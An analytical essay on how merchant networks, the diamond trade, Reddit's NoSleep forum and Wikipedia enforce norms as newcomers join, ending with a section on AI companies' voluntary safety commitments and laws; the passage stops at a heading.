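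Italian merchants found a partly private alternative. From the late thirteenth century, wealthy families created large firms with permanent capital and branches abroad. These firms owned property that foreign creditors could claim, and they could outlive their founders. They therefore offered some of the continuity that a town had once provided for its merchants, but only to people rich enough to belong to a firm or well connected enough to work for one.

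Collective liability persisted for generations. Of the 139 surviving letters on economic matters from the mayor of London between 1324 and 1333, 59 mentioned it, although only about a quarter of those concerned commercial transactions. Of 159 letters from 1360 to 1370, 55 mentioned it, and about half of those concerned contract enforcement. By then, international cases outnumbered domestic ones by 45%. Royal courts could pursue an English debtor within England, but a merchant who lent to a foreigner still often depended on threats against the foreigner's compatriots. England and Florence continued to retaliate against each other's merchants until 1460.

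## The diamond trade after new trading networks entered

Diamond dealers, like medieval lenders, face the risk that a debtor will leave town with the goods. For centuries they limited this risk largely by relying on Jewish merchant families, who shared trading clubs and often a religious community. In the 1980s, Jain merchants from Palanpur, in the Indian state of Gujarat, began to take over much of the business. They had a close network of their own, so dealers increasingly had to trust people whom a different community kept honest. Richman (2017) concludes in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants has eroded in recent years and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. The newcomers are only one possible cause, because the trade's main supplier, banks and product have also changed since the Jain merchants arrived.

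### Why stones sold on credit are easy to steal

A pound of diamonds can be worth more than $30 million, as Lee Benham points out in a review of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* for the Independent Institute. The stones fit in a pocket, sell in any country and are hard to identify. A buyer who takes a parcel on credit and disappears can sell it abroad before the seller gets a hearing. Even if he stays, judging whether the stones matched their description requires expertise that ordinary judges lack.

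Dealers could avoid the danger by demanding cash, but few buyers have enough of it. According to Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the De Beers cartel then controlled 80–85% of the world's rough diamonds and sold them to 150 to 200 selected dealers, called "sight holders". These dealers had to pay in full within seven days, but those who cut the stones themselves needed three or four months to sort, polish and sell them. Krawitz's *How two crises shaped the diamond trade* reports that manufacturers, further down the chain, typically sell polished stones on 30 to 60 days' credit. One large company could avoid selling on credit by taking stones all the way from mine to shop, but every cutter and courier it employed would have a chance to steal.

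Bernstein emphasises the advantages of private rules over litigation. Courts are slow, their awards are uncertain, and many dealers cannot easily borrow while they wait. Dealers also value secrecy. Richman goes further in his 2009 chapter, *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, arguing that courts cannot enforce these credit sales at all because the debtor can flee. The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different outcomes if informal enforcement weakens. Dealers can fall back on courts that are merely slow and expensive, but if courts are useless, they have to stop giving credit or find a way to trade that needs less of it.

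### Clubs, families and congregations

Much of the trade runs through clubs called bourses. The most important in the United States is the New York Diamond Dealers Club. When Bernstein studied it, an applicant needed two years' experience in the industry. The club displayed his photograph for ten days so that members could object, and if it admitted him, he spent two years on probation. Dealers from out of town could trade there only if a member introduced them and accepted full financial responsibility for what they did on the premises. In return, the member earned 1% of every deal they made.

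Members close a deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, which the club's rules treat as binding. But the rules do not rely entirely on trust. A buyer making an offer usually signs a sealed envelope that contains the stone and shows his terms, and the offer stands until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who regretted his offer could once have let it expire by refusing to answer the phone, so a seller who cannot reach him may write an acceptance on the envelope and ask a club director to certify the time. Bernstein explains that reputation is a weak safeguard here because an evasive buyer is hard to tell from a busy one.

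Members must also bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators. Anyone who goes to court without the club's permission risks a fine or expulsion. *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (Richman 2006) explains that the arbitrators keep a judgment secret as long as the loser pays promptly, but the system publicises merchants' broken promises. So a dealer who owes 50,000 has good reason to pay quietly if publicity would cost them 200,000 in future business. The disadvantage of secrecy is that other members may not hear about a dealer who keeps getting into disputes but always pays in the end.

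In 1992 the World Federation of Diamond Bourses linked twenty of these clubs, adding a second level of enforcement like the kind Dixit has modelled. A member of one club could trade at all of them, and each club had to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. A New York dealer who ignored a judgment could not simply start again with members of the Antwerp bourses.

According to Richman's *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, family ties discourage dealers who are about to retire from cheating on their last deal, because their children inherit their reputation. Religion matters most for cutters and brokers, who often handle stones worth far more than they own. Many in New York are ultra-Orthodox Jews. Benham recounts that Richman asked a fairly poor man carrying millions of dollars' worth of diamonds why he did not take them and go. "Where would I go?" he replied.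 A thief would lose his place in his community and harm his children's marriage prospects.

At the top of the supply chain, De Beers did much of the policing itself by monitoring the sight holders and giving a more profitable selection of stones to those who followed its rules. Banks were willing to lend to sight holders because De Beers had taken over most of the work of checking on them.

These arrangements made it hard for anyone without the right relatives to enter, and Richman thinks the trade lost a good deal of enterprise as a result. The arrangements also did little for people outside the trade. Dealers bought stones from warlords in African civil wars and mixed them with other stones in Antwerp and elsewhere. They came under serious pressure to stop only when campaigners, led by Global Witness, threatened the diamond's romantic image. The Kimberley Process, created in 2002, now requires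 a government-verified certificate of origin for every international shipment of rough diamonds.

### How the Palanpuris entered

Palanpuri Jains had been cutting diamonds for centuries, but until the 1980s they worked in small workshops with no connection to the world market. Some then asked master cutters from their home villages to guide large factories, where wages were much lower than in Antwerp, Israel or New York. Family members abroad helped them reach buyers. By the time of Richman's 2009 chapter, India polished nine out of ten diamonds sold each year, and cutting factories in Gujarat employed more than 700,000 people.

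Merchants followed the cutters into the trading centres. Only twenty-five Jain families lived in Antwerp in 1937. By the time Benham reviewed Richman's book, Jains dominated the trade there and handled an estimated 80% of the diamonds sold worldwide. In New York, Indians made up 2% of the club's members in the late 1980s and about 15% by 2006. Many of them were Palanpuri Jains, and by 2009 the members had elected an Indian merchant to the club's board.

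The club became more diverse as it shrank, from about 2,000 members in 1992 to 1,800 in 2006. If it also had about 2,000 in the late 1980s, these percentages mean that the number of Indian members rose from roughly 40 to 270, while the number of other members fell from about 1,960 to 1,530. Growing membership therefore cannot explain any loss of trust within the club. Growth could still explain a loss of trust in the world diamond trade, because the Indian side of it expanded enormously.

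Benham suggests that the Jain communities that entered the trade may be even more tightly knit than Orthodox Jewish ones in their rules about marriage, diet and conduct, and members lose just as much by leaving. The newcomers also face the same limits on expansion as Jewish dealers. One Indian dealer quoted in Richman's chapter complained that he had remained a small exporter because he had no brother to send to live in Antwerp.

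Richman thinks Jewish merchants dominated the trade for so long because their communities could enforce credit sales, and he cites the Palanpuris' success as support because their community could too. If Jewish merchants had owed their position to a cartel that favoured insiders, it would be surprising that other groups entered and that trade between ethnic groups became common. His explanation is plausible, but the Palanpuris also had much lower wages. Cheap, skilled cutting might have won them a large share of the work even if they had been no better than others at enforcing debts.

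### Trade between two networks

When a Jain dealer in Antwerp buys stones on credit from a Jewish dealer and does not pay, the two communities have to cooperate to punish him. The seller's friends can refuse to deal with him, but the buyer's most valuable ties are with people who may never have met the seller. Richman recognises this difficulty but argues that each community has an incentive to discipline members who cheat outsiders, because a reputation for honesty brings all its members more business. Fearon and Laitin described this as in-group policing. Richman adds that it takes considerable political resolve and becomes harder as each community grows and its members know each other less well.

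The bourses help by giving dealers from different communities common rules and arbitrators and a public record of membership. But how much a dealer loses by cheating depends on who then refuses to deal with him. Suppose his good standing is worth 100, of which 80 comes from business within his own network and 20 from business with outsiders. If only the outsiders shun him, he loses 20, so he would still gain by dishonestly keeping a parcel worth 30. If his own network shuns him too, he loses all 100. If half of his business were with outsiders, he would lose 50 when they shunned him, which would be enough to deter him even if his own network did nothing.

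Growth could make the Palanpuri network harder for others to discipline, even if its members remained as honest with each other as before. A network that handles more of the chain from cutting to sale depends less on outsiders, and a Jewish dealer who buys most of his polished stones from Indian manufacturers will find it expensive to refuse to deal with one of them. This is an inference from the enforcement condition, and confirming it would require data on how often dealers pay debts within and between networks.

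Richman's observations in 2009 were more encouraging. Antwerp and New York had successfully organised trade between communities despite the extra cost, and many different ethnic networks were doing well. The arrangement was still working roughly two decades after the Palanpuris began their expansion, though Richman warned of trouble if the trade kept expanding.

### Disputes about arbitration

The club's arbitration still had problems. *Arbitration Justice in Absentia* (Even-Zohar, 2008) describes a $640,000 judgment that a New York panel made against a member in his absence. The trade magazine JCK reported that in Israel a retired judge would preside over arbitrations worth $400,000 or more. The chairman of the Israel Diamond Institute hoped that a neutral outsider would reduce disputes about the arbitrations themselves. An attorney in the same report praised the New York club for restoring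 its tribunal's credibility, which suggests that the tribunal had lost some credibility and later regained it.

Dealers who distrust the arbitrators will be less inclined to act on their judgments, which lowers q in the enforcement condition. Ethnic diversity can cause this distrust if a dealer suspects that a panel will favour its own community. But larger sums, poor procedure or an arbitrator's business ties to one side could cause it just as easily, even when everyone belongs to the same community.

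The clubs had never been entirely free of the courts, either. Members who agree not to deal with someone may be breaking antitrust law, which restricts collective boycotts. Richman's *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* examines cases from New York courts in 1952, 1983 and 2006, the first two from before the Palanpuris were a large presence in the city. In *An Essay on Diamonds, Trust, and Antitrust* (2019), Foer, a former jewellery executive, summarises Richman as asking courts to weigh the benefits of certain boycotts against the harm, because dealers need boycotts where courts fail. If judges banned boycotts altogether, the clubs would lose the sanction that their own judgments depend on.

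### Other reasons for trust to fall

Bernstein noticed signs of change when Indian merchants were still rare in New York, making up only about 2% of the club's members in the late 1980s. Younger dealers knew their trading partners less well and worried more about misunderstanding or breach, so they often put the main terms of a deal in writing. The industry was already moving from enforcement within a small, homogeneous group towards a system that used technology to spread news of reputations between distant markets. The arrival of Indian merchants in the club is therefore very unlikely to have started these changes.

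Grading certificates are a more likely cause. In the late 1970s, the Gemological Institute of America began issuing reports that described polished stones in standard terms. A private company then published a weekly price list. Dealers with little expertise could now enter the trade, so competition increased and prices fell. Retailers also learned more about what manufacturers had paid, which cut the manufacturers' margins. Better information about the stones reduced the reward for being a trusted dealer.

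Thin margins are dangerous because a dealer who steals a parcel keeps its whole value, while an honest dealer earns only a small percentage of it. For example, suppose a dealer buys six parcels a year on credit, one after another, for 100,000 each. Leaving the trade would be worth 60,000 to him in total, and he discounts future income at 10% a year. The table assumes that everyone would hear of a theft and refuse to deal with him again.

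| Situation | Gain from keeping one parcel | Honest profit per year | Value of good standing | Stake | Does he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% margin | 100,000 | 18,000 | 180,000 | 120,000 | Yes |
| 2% margin | 100,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | No |
| 3% margin, but prices have halved | 50,000 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 | No |

When the margin falls by a third, a dealer's stake falls by half, because his outside option has not changed. A general fall in diamond prices does even more damage, because it halves what he can steal but cuts his stake by three-quarters. Martin Rapaport, whose company publishes the price list, raises the same worry in *Trust and Verification*, where he asks whether dealers can still trust one another when firms are barely profitable.

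De Beers also lost much of its power to discipline dealers. It managed close to 100% of the world's rough diamonds in the 1960s but only about 65% by 2006, after large mines opened in Canada and Australia and the Russian producer Alrosa periodically sold outside the cartel. A dealer with other sources of stones has less to fear from being excluded from De Beers' sales. De Beers still tried to use the threat of exclusion. JCK's *‘Best Practice Principles’* lists rules that forbid De Beers' customers to pass off synthetic stones as natural, whether or not the stones came from De Beers. The loss of control weakened both De Beers' formal supervision and gossip among dealers, and either change would have made credit riskier.

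Banks cut their lending to the sector after the 2008 financial crisis. Krawitz describes this as a turning point, because manufacturers had relied on bank loans to cover the long gap between buying rough stones and being paid by their customers. In Rapaport's *Credit Alert*, sellers say they cannot insist on cash because their buyers have none. A dealer in this position may default only because his customers have not paid him. The threat of exclusion cannot make him pay money he does not have, and if many dealers default at the same time, it becomes hard to tell which of them were dishonest and which were unable to pay.

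Brands and online sales, by contrast, reduce the need for trust between dealers. In 2001 De Beers formed a joint venture with the luxury group LVMH to sell diamonds in its own shops. A customer who relies on the De Beers name does not need a chain of brokers who know and trust each other. Websites also began to do some of the brokers' work of matching stones with buyers. By the time of Richman's chapter, they accounted for 15% of American sales by some measures, though many in the trade doubted that pictures could replace personal inspection. Enforcement could weaken even if brokers remained, because exclusion would deter them less if they had less business to lose.

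Laboratory-grown stones make cheating harder to detect, because a dealer who returns a synthetic stone in place of a natural one may go unnoticed. The risk is greatest for tiny stones, which are expensive to test relative to their value. One source quoted in a National Jeweler analysis called the volume of undisclosed synthetic small stones entering the market "staggering". An executive at the Gemological Institute of America also thought the risk of finding synthetics in the supply chain was reasonably high. The difficulty of detecting synthetics lowers p in the enforcement condition for every network, old or new.

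Detection may also improve. Benham expects that a cheap way to identify individual diamonds, perhaps with artificial intelligence, would make dealers depend much less on marriage, ethnic and religious ties. It would also help courts recover stolen stones. The informal order might then shrink because dealers no longer needed it.

### The trade in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, a dealer in Manhattan's diamond district pleaded guilty to grand larceny for defrauding two other merchants by swapping three natural diamonds for laboratory-grown ones. He was likely to receive five years' probation, according to National Jeweler's *NYC Diamond Dealer Pleads Guilty to Lab-Grown Diamond Swaps* (2025). He had been indicted for pocketing the real stones and substituting fakes, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers of $460,000*. The case shows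 that prosecutors can act when they can identify the stones and the suspect. It does not show whether civil courts have become better at collecting debts from dealers who flee, or how common swaps are.

Falling prices are a broader threat. Fortune (2024) quoted an executive who blamed the industry's crisis above all on the rapid growth of laboratory-grown stones, but the article also pointed to fewer engagements and a slump in luxury spending. Naked Capitalism's *Can This Industry Be Saved?* (2025) reported that sales and prices of natural diamonds had plunged, and that De Beers was trying to dispose of its core diamond business. By August 2026 the supply of natural diamonds was falling to its lowest level since 1987, according to a summary alongside Rough & Polished's *Diamond market crash is Africa’s opportunity, not its crisis*. The reported price for De Beers was as low as $1 billion,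 down from a former valuation of over $9 billion.

For a dealer, a shrinking trade resembles the last row of the table. His good standing is worth less, whichever network he belongs to, and he has less to pass on to his children. But dealers who cannot move into another business may guard their reputation more carefully, since it is one of the few assets they have left.

### How much the newcomers can explain

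The possible causes overlap in time, but they should weaken enforcement in different places.

| Change | When it was under way | Where defaults or cheating should rise first |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and price lists | From the late 1970s | Among dealers with thin margins, within every network |
| Entry of Palanpuri and other networks | From the 1980s | In deals between networks |
| Loss of De Beers' control | By the 1990s and 2000s | Among sight holders and their customers |
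| Brands and online sales | From about 2000 | Among brokers and small dealers with less business to lose |
| Less bank credit | After 2008 | Among manufacturers with large debts, whether honest or not |
| Laboratory-grown stones | A major threat by the 2020s | In sales of stones that are expensive to test |

If defaults had risen mainly between Jewish and Indian dealers, while dealers within each group kept paying one another, the entry of new trading networks would be the most likely cause. If defaults had risen similarly within both groups, margins, credit or prices would be more likely causes. Richman reports a general loss of trust, which is consistent with either pattern.

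The timing counts against the simplest version of the entry explanation. Written terms were spreading in New York before many Indians had joined the club, and trade between communities still worked in 2009, when India already polished most of the world's diamonds. Entry may still have made informal enforcement more fragile. When credit becomes scarce, two networks that trade successfully in good years may find it harder to agree on who is cheating and who is unlucky, because each hears mainly from its own members.

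The case better supports the narrower claim that strangers can enter a trade built on reputation without destroying it if they bring strong enforcement of their own and join common institutions. It provides much less evidence about entrants who do neither, because such people would have struggled to buy diamonds on credit and so were largely kept out of the trade.

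## How communities take in newcomers and keep their norms

Many newcomers have no other community that holds them to good behavior, so the one they join has to teach or enforce its norms itself. Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, did this for years. Every September, new university students got access and annoyed the regulars by ignoring local customs, until they learned the customs or left. In the early 1990s, America Online connected its customers to Usenet, and newcomers kept arriving without a long enough break for the regulars to recover. People still call this the "Eternal September". Other communities, however, have grown several times over without losing their norms.

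### Slower entry

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether a group can keep a norm that it formed while it was small. In his game, each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. Weber's table of payoffs, in dollars, amounts to

payoff = 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice)

Each player earns 90 cents if all choose 7, and 30 cents if all choose 1. But a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents, so people choose 7 only if they trust everyone else to do the same. In earlier experiments, both players in 86% of pairs were choosing 7 by the fifth round, but in every group of eight or more, at least one person was choosing 1 by then.

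Weber brought together 12 students for each session. In some sessions all 12 played from the start. In the others, two students played alone for five or six rounds before the rest joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew.

| Type of session | Number of sessions | What entrants saw | Lowest choice once 12 people were playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 players from the start | 5 | No entrants | Fell to 1 in all five |
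| Grown from 2 to 12, with history | 9 | The lowest choice in every earlier round | Stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds in five sessions, including three at 7 |
| Grown from 2 to 12, without history | 3 | Nothing | 1 in all three |

Slow growth with history worked in about half of the sessions. Even the groups that eventually failed were above 1 when they had nine members. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between the history groups and those that started large is significant only at the 10% level when each session counts as one observation.

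People may also not realise that groups need to grow slowly. In a related experiment, Weber let one participant in each session act as manager and decide when to add players. All four managers expanded too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

Weber's game tests coordination, and nobody in it gains by cheating. Once everyone chooses 7, a player who drops to 6 loses 10 cents. In the enforcement condition, g is negative, so the norm needs no punishment. The result applies best to customs such as a shared technical standard, which newcomers will want to follow once they know that everyone else does. It applies less well to credit, because a shopkeeper who knows the wholesalers' history can still gain 30 by keeping the cloth.

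Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, ran an experiment on group growth in which students could profit by cheating. They divided 252 students into sets of six. In each round, every student received 20 units to keep or put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied and shared equally among the group. The multiplier rose from 1.31 in a pair to 2 in a group of six. If everyone contributed everything, each student earned 40 units in a group of six, compared with about 26 in a pair. But a contributor in the larger group got back only a third of each unit, so each student earned more by contributing nothing.

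In an experiment by Ranehill and colleagues, the two students in each set of six who contributed most in the first round became a pair, and the other four formed a separate, less cooperative group. The four later joined the pair, either all at once or one every second round. Cooperation began to collapse almost immediately when all four arrived together, but lasted much longer when they arrived one by one, because the original pair reduced their contributions less and the newcomers increased theirs more. Students saw only average contributions, so they could not shun individuals. The researchers think slow entry worked by preserving each person's belief that the others would contribute.

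Slow entry delays the benefits of a larger group, and incumbents may stop growth too soon. In a third version of the experiment, members voted on how many people to admit. They kept cooperation high but stopped at intermediate sizes, and average earnings were about as low as under fast entry. People who had recently joined from the less cooperative group opposed further growth most strongly. Groups seem less cautious when nobody gains by cheating. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let groups merge and members leave in a coordination game similar to Weber's, and large, efficient groups prevailed in most cases (*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*).

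Outside the laboratory, people waiting to join a community can go elsewhere. A community that grows by 10% a year takes just over seven years to double. In that time, those still waiting may set up a rival, which would give existing members a better alternative to staying.

### Teaching newcomers the group's history

In Weber's sessions without history, the lowest choice was below 7 by the time the group had four members and had fallen to 1 by the time it had eight. At least six of the ten entrants in each session began with a choice below 7, so the drop was never due to one careless entrant alone.

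The incumbents also knew that the entrants had not seen the group's history. In Weber's model, uninformed entrants make everyone, including the people who know the history, less certain of what others will do. An induction that incumbents can see should therefore work better than a handbook that each newcomer reads alone.

When people can gain by cheating, knowing each other's history is not enough to keep them cooperating. In the experiment by Ranehill and colleagues, all the students could see how much both groups had contributed on average, yet cooperation still broke down when newcomers entered quickly. The entrants knew they were joining a generous pair, but the pair also knew that the entrants had not been generous.

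The history also has to be worth copying. In one of Weber's sessions, the lowest choice fell by one each time somebody joined. Several players came to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. A community that keeps telling newcomers that things used to be better might likewise encourage further decline by leading them to expect it.

Teaching newcomers well takes established members' time, and quicker substitutes are less effective. In a study of Wikipedia, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) cite evidence that standard welcome messages did less than personal ones to keep newcomers contributing.

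### Sponsors and apprenticeships

A sponsor teaches the newcomer and gives the community somebody to hold responsible. But the more a sponsor has to risk, the harder it can be for a stranger to find one. Sponsors in the New York diamond club earned a 1% commission and were fully liable for their visitors, so they would lose money if a visitor defaulted on more than 1% of the value of his deals. They therefore had good reason to introduce only people they knew well, which would keep out honest strangers with no friends in the trade.

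A community could make sponsors liable for only a tenth of the losses. A sponsor on the same commission would then break even at a default rate of 10%, so he would introduce more strangers but choose them less carefully.

Apprenticeship also limits how fast a community can grow. If each member can train one newcomer at a time and training takes two years, the community can at most double every two years. Wikipedia's volunteers organised mentoring, but Halfaker and colleagues report that it failed to serve most newcomers.

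### Local monitors and a small upper body

A single monitor struggles as a market spreads out, because distant trades cost more to check. Dixit proposes dividing his circle of traders into local markets, each with its own monitor. Each monitor sends a central office a short message that names the local cheats or confirms that there are none. The office passes the names on to the other markets, and traders can still do business anywhere. The federation of diamond bourses works roughly this way.

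Let C be the circumference of the circle, D the number of trades per unit of length, and φ the cost of checking a trade for each unit of distance. One monitor for the whole circle costs φDC²/4, because a larger circle contains more trades and they are farther away on average. If there are M local markets, each of length L = C/M, the total cost is

M × (φDL²/4 + ψC)

where ψC is the cost of each market's messages, which also rises with the size of the circle. Adding markets brings monitors closer to the trades but requires more messages. Dixit finds that the cheapest number of markets is M = ½√(φDC/ψ), which brings the total cost to √(φψD) × C^(3/2). Two levels then cost less than one if φDC is greater than 16ψ. The table sets φ, ψ and D to 1.

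| Circumference (C) | Cost with one monitor | Best number of local markets | Cost with two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 64 | 2 | 64 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10 | 8,000 |

The second level wastes money in a small market but saves a great deal in a large one, although costs still rise faster than trade. As the circle grows from 16 to 400, the cost per trade rises from 4 to 20 with two levels, but reaches 100 with a single monitor. The two-level system handles crowding even better. If twice as many people trade in the same space, its total cost rises by only 41%, while a single monitor's cost doubles.

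These savings depend on messages being short, which requires cheating to be rare. Dixit also assumes that monitors detect every offence and that traders everywhere punish anyone a monitor names. In practice, a local monitor may favour his compatriots.

Such bias is hard to detect from the centre, because a monitor who shields his own members reports no offences, just as a monitor with honest members would. If a local monitor hid half of the offences against outsiders, the shopkeeper's expected loss from cheating an outsider would fall from 38.9 to 19.4, below the 30 he could gain.

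Dixit suggests that a foreign observer could attend each country's arbitration hearings, perhaps with a right of appeal. But the observer would have to travel and learn the local customs, which is part of the work that local monitoring was meant to avoid.

### Appointed enforcers on a Reddit forum

NoSleep is a Reddit forum where people post horror stories. Readers must treat every story as true, so even complimenting the author on a "nice story" breaks the rules. In May 2014, Reddit began subscribing all new users to NoSleep automatically. The forum had taken four years to reach about 240,000 subscribers, and it grew to more than two million in the next year, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Surviving an “Eternal September”*. Existing subscribers could not have trained the newcomers through apprenticeship, since each would have had to take on more than seven.

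For *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed 12 participants in NoSleep, a Reddit forum for horror stories that readers treat as true, to find out how it survived a surge of newcomers. The moderators knew the surge was coming and had recruited help in advance, and there were about a dozen of them when it began. They agreed on decisions in a private forum and applied the rules strictly. Ordinary members voted down comments that spoiled the illusion until Reddit hid them, or reported them to the moderators with one click. Software dealt with obvious violations, displayed the rules in the comment box and limited each writer to one story every 24 hours. People who had broken a rule by mistake could correct their work and submit it again.

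The forum became more restrictive as a result. Moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable, to exclude demons and vampires. This annoyed experienced writers who thought they could write such stories well. One writer said he now contributed less, and another member found the comments unnatural. Only one of the 12 interviewees described themselves as a former member, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who left because of the surge or the stricter rules.

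*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analysed 45.7 million comments from NoSleep and nine other forums that Reddit had promoted in the same way. Average scores (upvotes minus downvotes) dipped around the time of the promotion, then rose above their old level. Complaints about poor content did not increase, and discussion topics did not become more like those on the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators removed more than about 10% of comments.

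In *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”* (2017), the NoSleep researchers welcomed these results as a sign that their own findings apply more widely. But newcomers vote too, so scores may have recovered partly because newcomers outnumbered the old members and liked different things. Lin and colleagues did not separate the two groups. Their study was also limited to forums that Reddit had chosen to promote, which were probably healthier than average.

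Subscriber numbers overstate how many people took part in NoSleep. The number who commented each month jumped when Reddit promoted the forum but grew by only about 8% over the following year. Newcomers may still have kept arriving, since Lin and colleagues suggest that the total levels off when as many people leave as join. If so, the moderators had to keep teaching the rules to new people.

### How Wikipedia's defences turned away good newcomers

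Wikipedia grew rapidly between 2004 and 2007, and its volunteers developed written policies and software to protect the encyclopedia from bad edits. Some programs "revert" an edit automatically, restoring the previous version. By 2012 one of them was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools let a person approve or reject an edit with a single click.

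Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know which newcomers these defences were rejecting. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers judged the first edits of about 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without knowing when the edits were made. They counted anyone who was at least trying to be helpful as a desirable newcomer.

| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
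|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The share of desirable newcomers stayed at roughly 80% from 2006 onwards, so a decline in newcomer quality cannot explain the change. Newcomers were less likely to stay if others had reverted their edits, and even less likely if the reverts were made with software tools, though this second estimate is imprecise.

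When most newcomers mean well, even a fairly accurate filter turns away many of them. Suppose 80 of 100 newcomers mean well and the other 20 are vandals. If editors revert 18% of the well-meaning newcomers, or about 14, and 18 of the vandals, nearly half of the people they revert are trying to help.

But first-session reverts cannot explain most of the decline. Even if every affected newcomer had left, the increase in their share from 6.1% to 18.2% would have lowered the share of newcomers who stayed only from 25.6% to about 22%. Deleted articles and later reverts may explain some of the remaining drop. Each percentage is also based on only about 80 people, so chance may have exaggerated the change. Halfaker and colleagues claim only that Wikipedia's defences were part of the cause.

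Wikipedia may have needed fewer editors once it had covered the main subjects, though Halfaker and colleagues point out that only 0.362% of its articles had earned a "good" rating. Editors might also have found something better to do, since English Wikipedia began to decline around the time Facebook took off. However, The Signpost (2020), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reports that similar communities peaked later, which suggests that much of the cause was internal to the communities.

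### What strict entry and formal rules displace

Wikipedia and NoSleep both enforced their rules strictly, but they asked different things of newcomers and researchers judged them differently.

| | Wikipedia | NoSleep |
|---|---|---|
| Type of growth | Several years of rapid growth | A sudden and sustained surge that moderators expected |
| What most newcomers had to do | Write text that met detailed standards | Read, vote and avoid spoiling the illusion |
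| Response to an honest mistake | Often a revert and a prewritten warning | Removal, with a chance to correct and resubmit |
| What researchers measured | Whether good newcomers stayed | How participants thought the forum had coped |

The last row makes the contrast between failure and success less certain. NoSleep may also have lost many good newcomers, but nobody counted them. Such losses would have harmed it less, because a forum needs only a small share of its readers to write stories, while an encyclopedia needs a steady supply of new editors. Kiene and colleagues accept that the same techniques may both prevent chaos and deter newcomers.

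The two cases differ more clearly in how formal enforcement affected voluntary policing. On Wikipedia, editors who reverted someone's change were expected to discuss it if that person wanted to. When new editors opened such a discussion in 2010, those who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time, down from 67% in 2005. Users of Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied an average of 7% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because editors who disliked discussion were more likely to choose Huggle. The software helped stop vandalism, but newcomers missed many conversations that might have taught them the norms. On NoSleep, the moderators relied on members to report violations, so formal enforcement gave members a reason to keep watching.

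Written rules can also prevent newcomers from shaping the norms they must follow. In 2006, Wikipedia's editors proposed 348 new policies and guidelines and adopted 24. By 2011, the number of proposals had fallen to 16. Editors were also more likely to undo changes to existing policies when newcomers made them. Newer editors had more success contributing to essays, which are not binding.

Kiene and colleagues warn that measures which prevent disaster during a surge of newcomers may be wrong for a community once growth slows, and may be difficult to change by then. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined, so the community needed new editors more than it had during the surge. Yet among desirable newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share rejected with software tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40% in 2010.

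## New AI labs and the conditional commitments of established ones

AI companies have less power to enforce norms among themselves than Reddit's moderators, who can delete a newcomer's post, or a cloth wholesaler, who can refuse a defaulter's order. If a new lab releases a powerful model without testing it, its rivals can complain, but they cannot stop people from using it. Even so, the leading companies have made similar safety promises since 2023, at first without any law requiring them. New labs can weaken these norms directly by ignoring them, and indirectly because some established labs have promised to be careful only while their competitors are careful too.

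### Who promised what

The norms at issue concern four things a developer does when it builds and releases a model:

- It publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards.
- It issues a system card with each release, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and risks.
- It tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before it makes the model available.
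- It holds back a model that it judges too dangerous.

Publishing a system card takes some staff time and may embarrass a company, but a company that holds back a model can lose its lead over rivals. The gain from a breach, g in the enforcement condition, is therefore much larger for a commitment to hold back a model than for a commitment to publish a system card.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models, protect the trained parameters from theft and report publicly on safety. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept their promises.

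Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after developing it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

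Part of this is now law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws require developers to publish a framework but leave much of its content to them, because developers still define their own thresholds.

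On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign the accord.

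### Do late joiners comply less?

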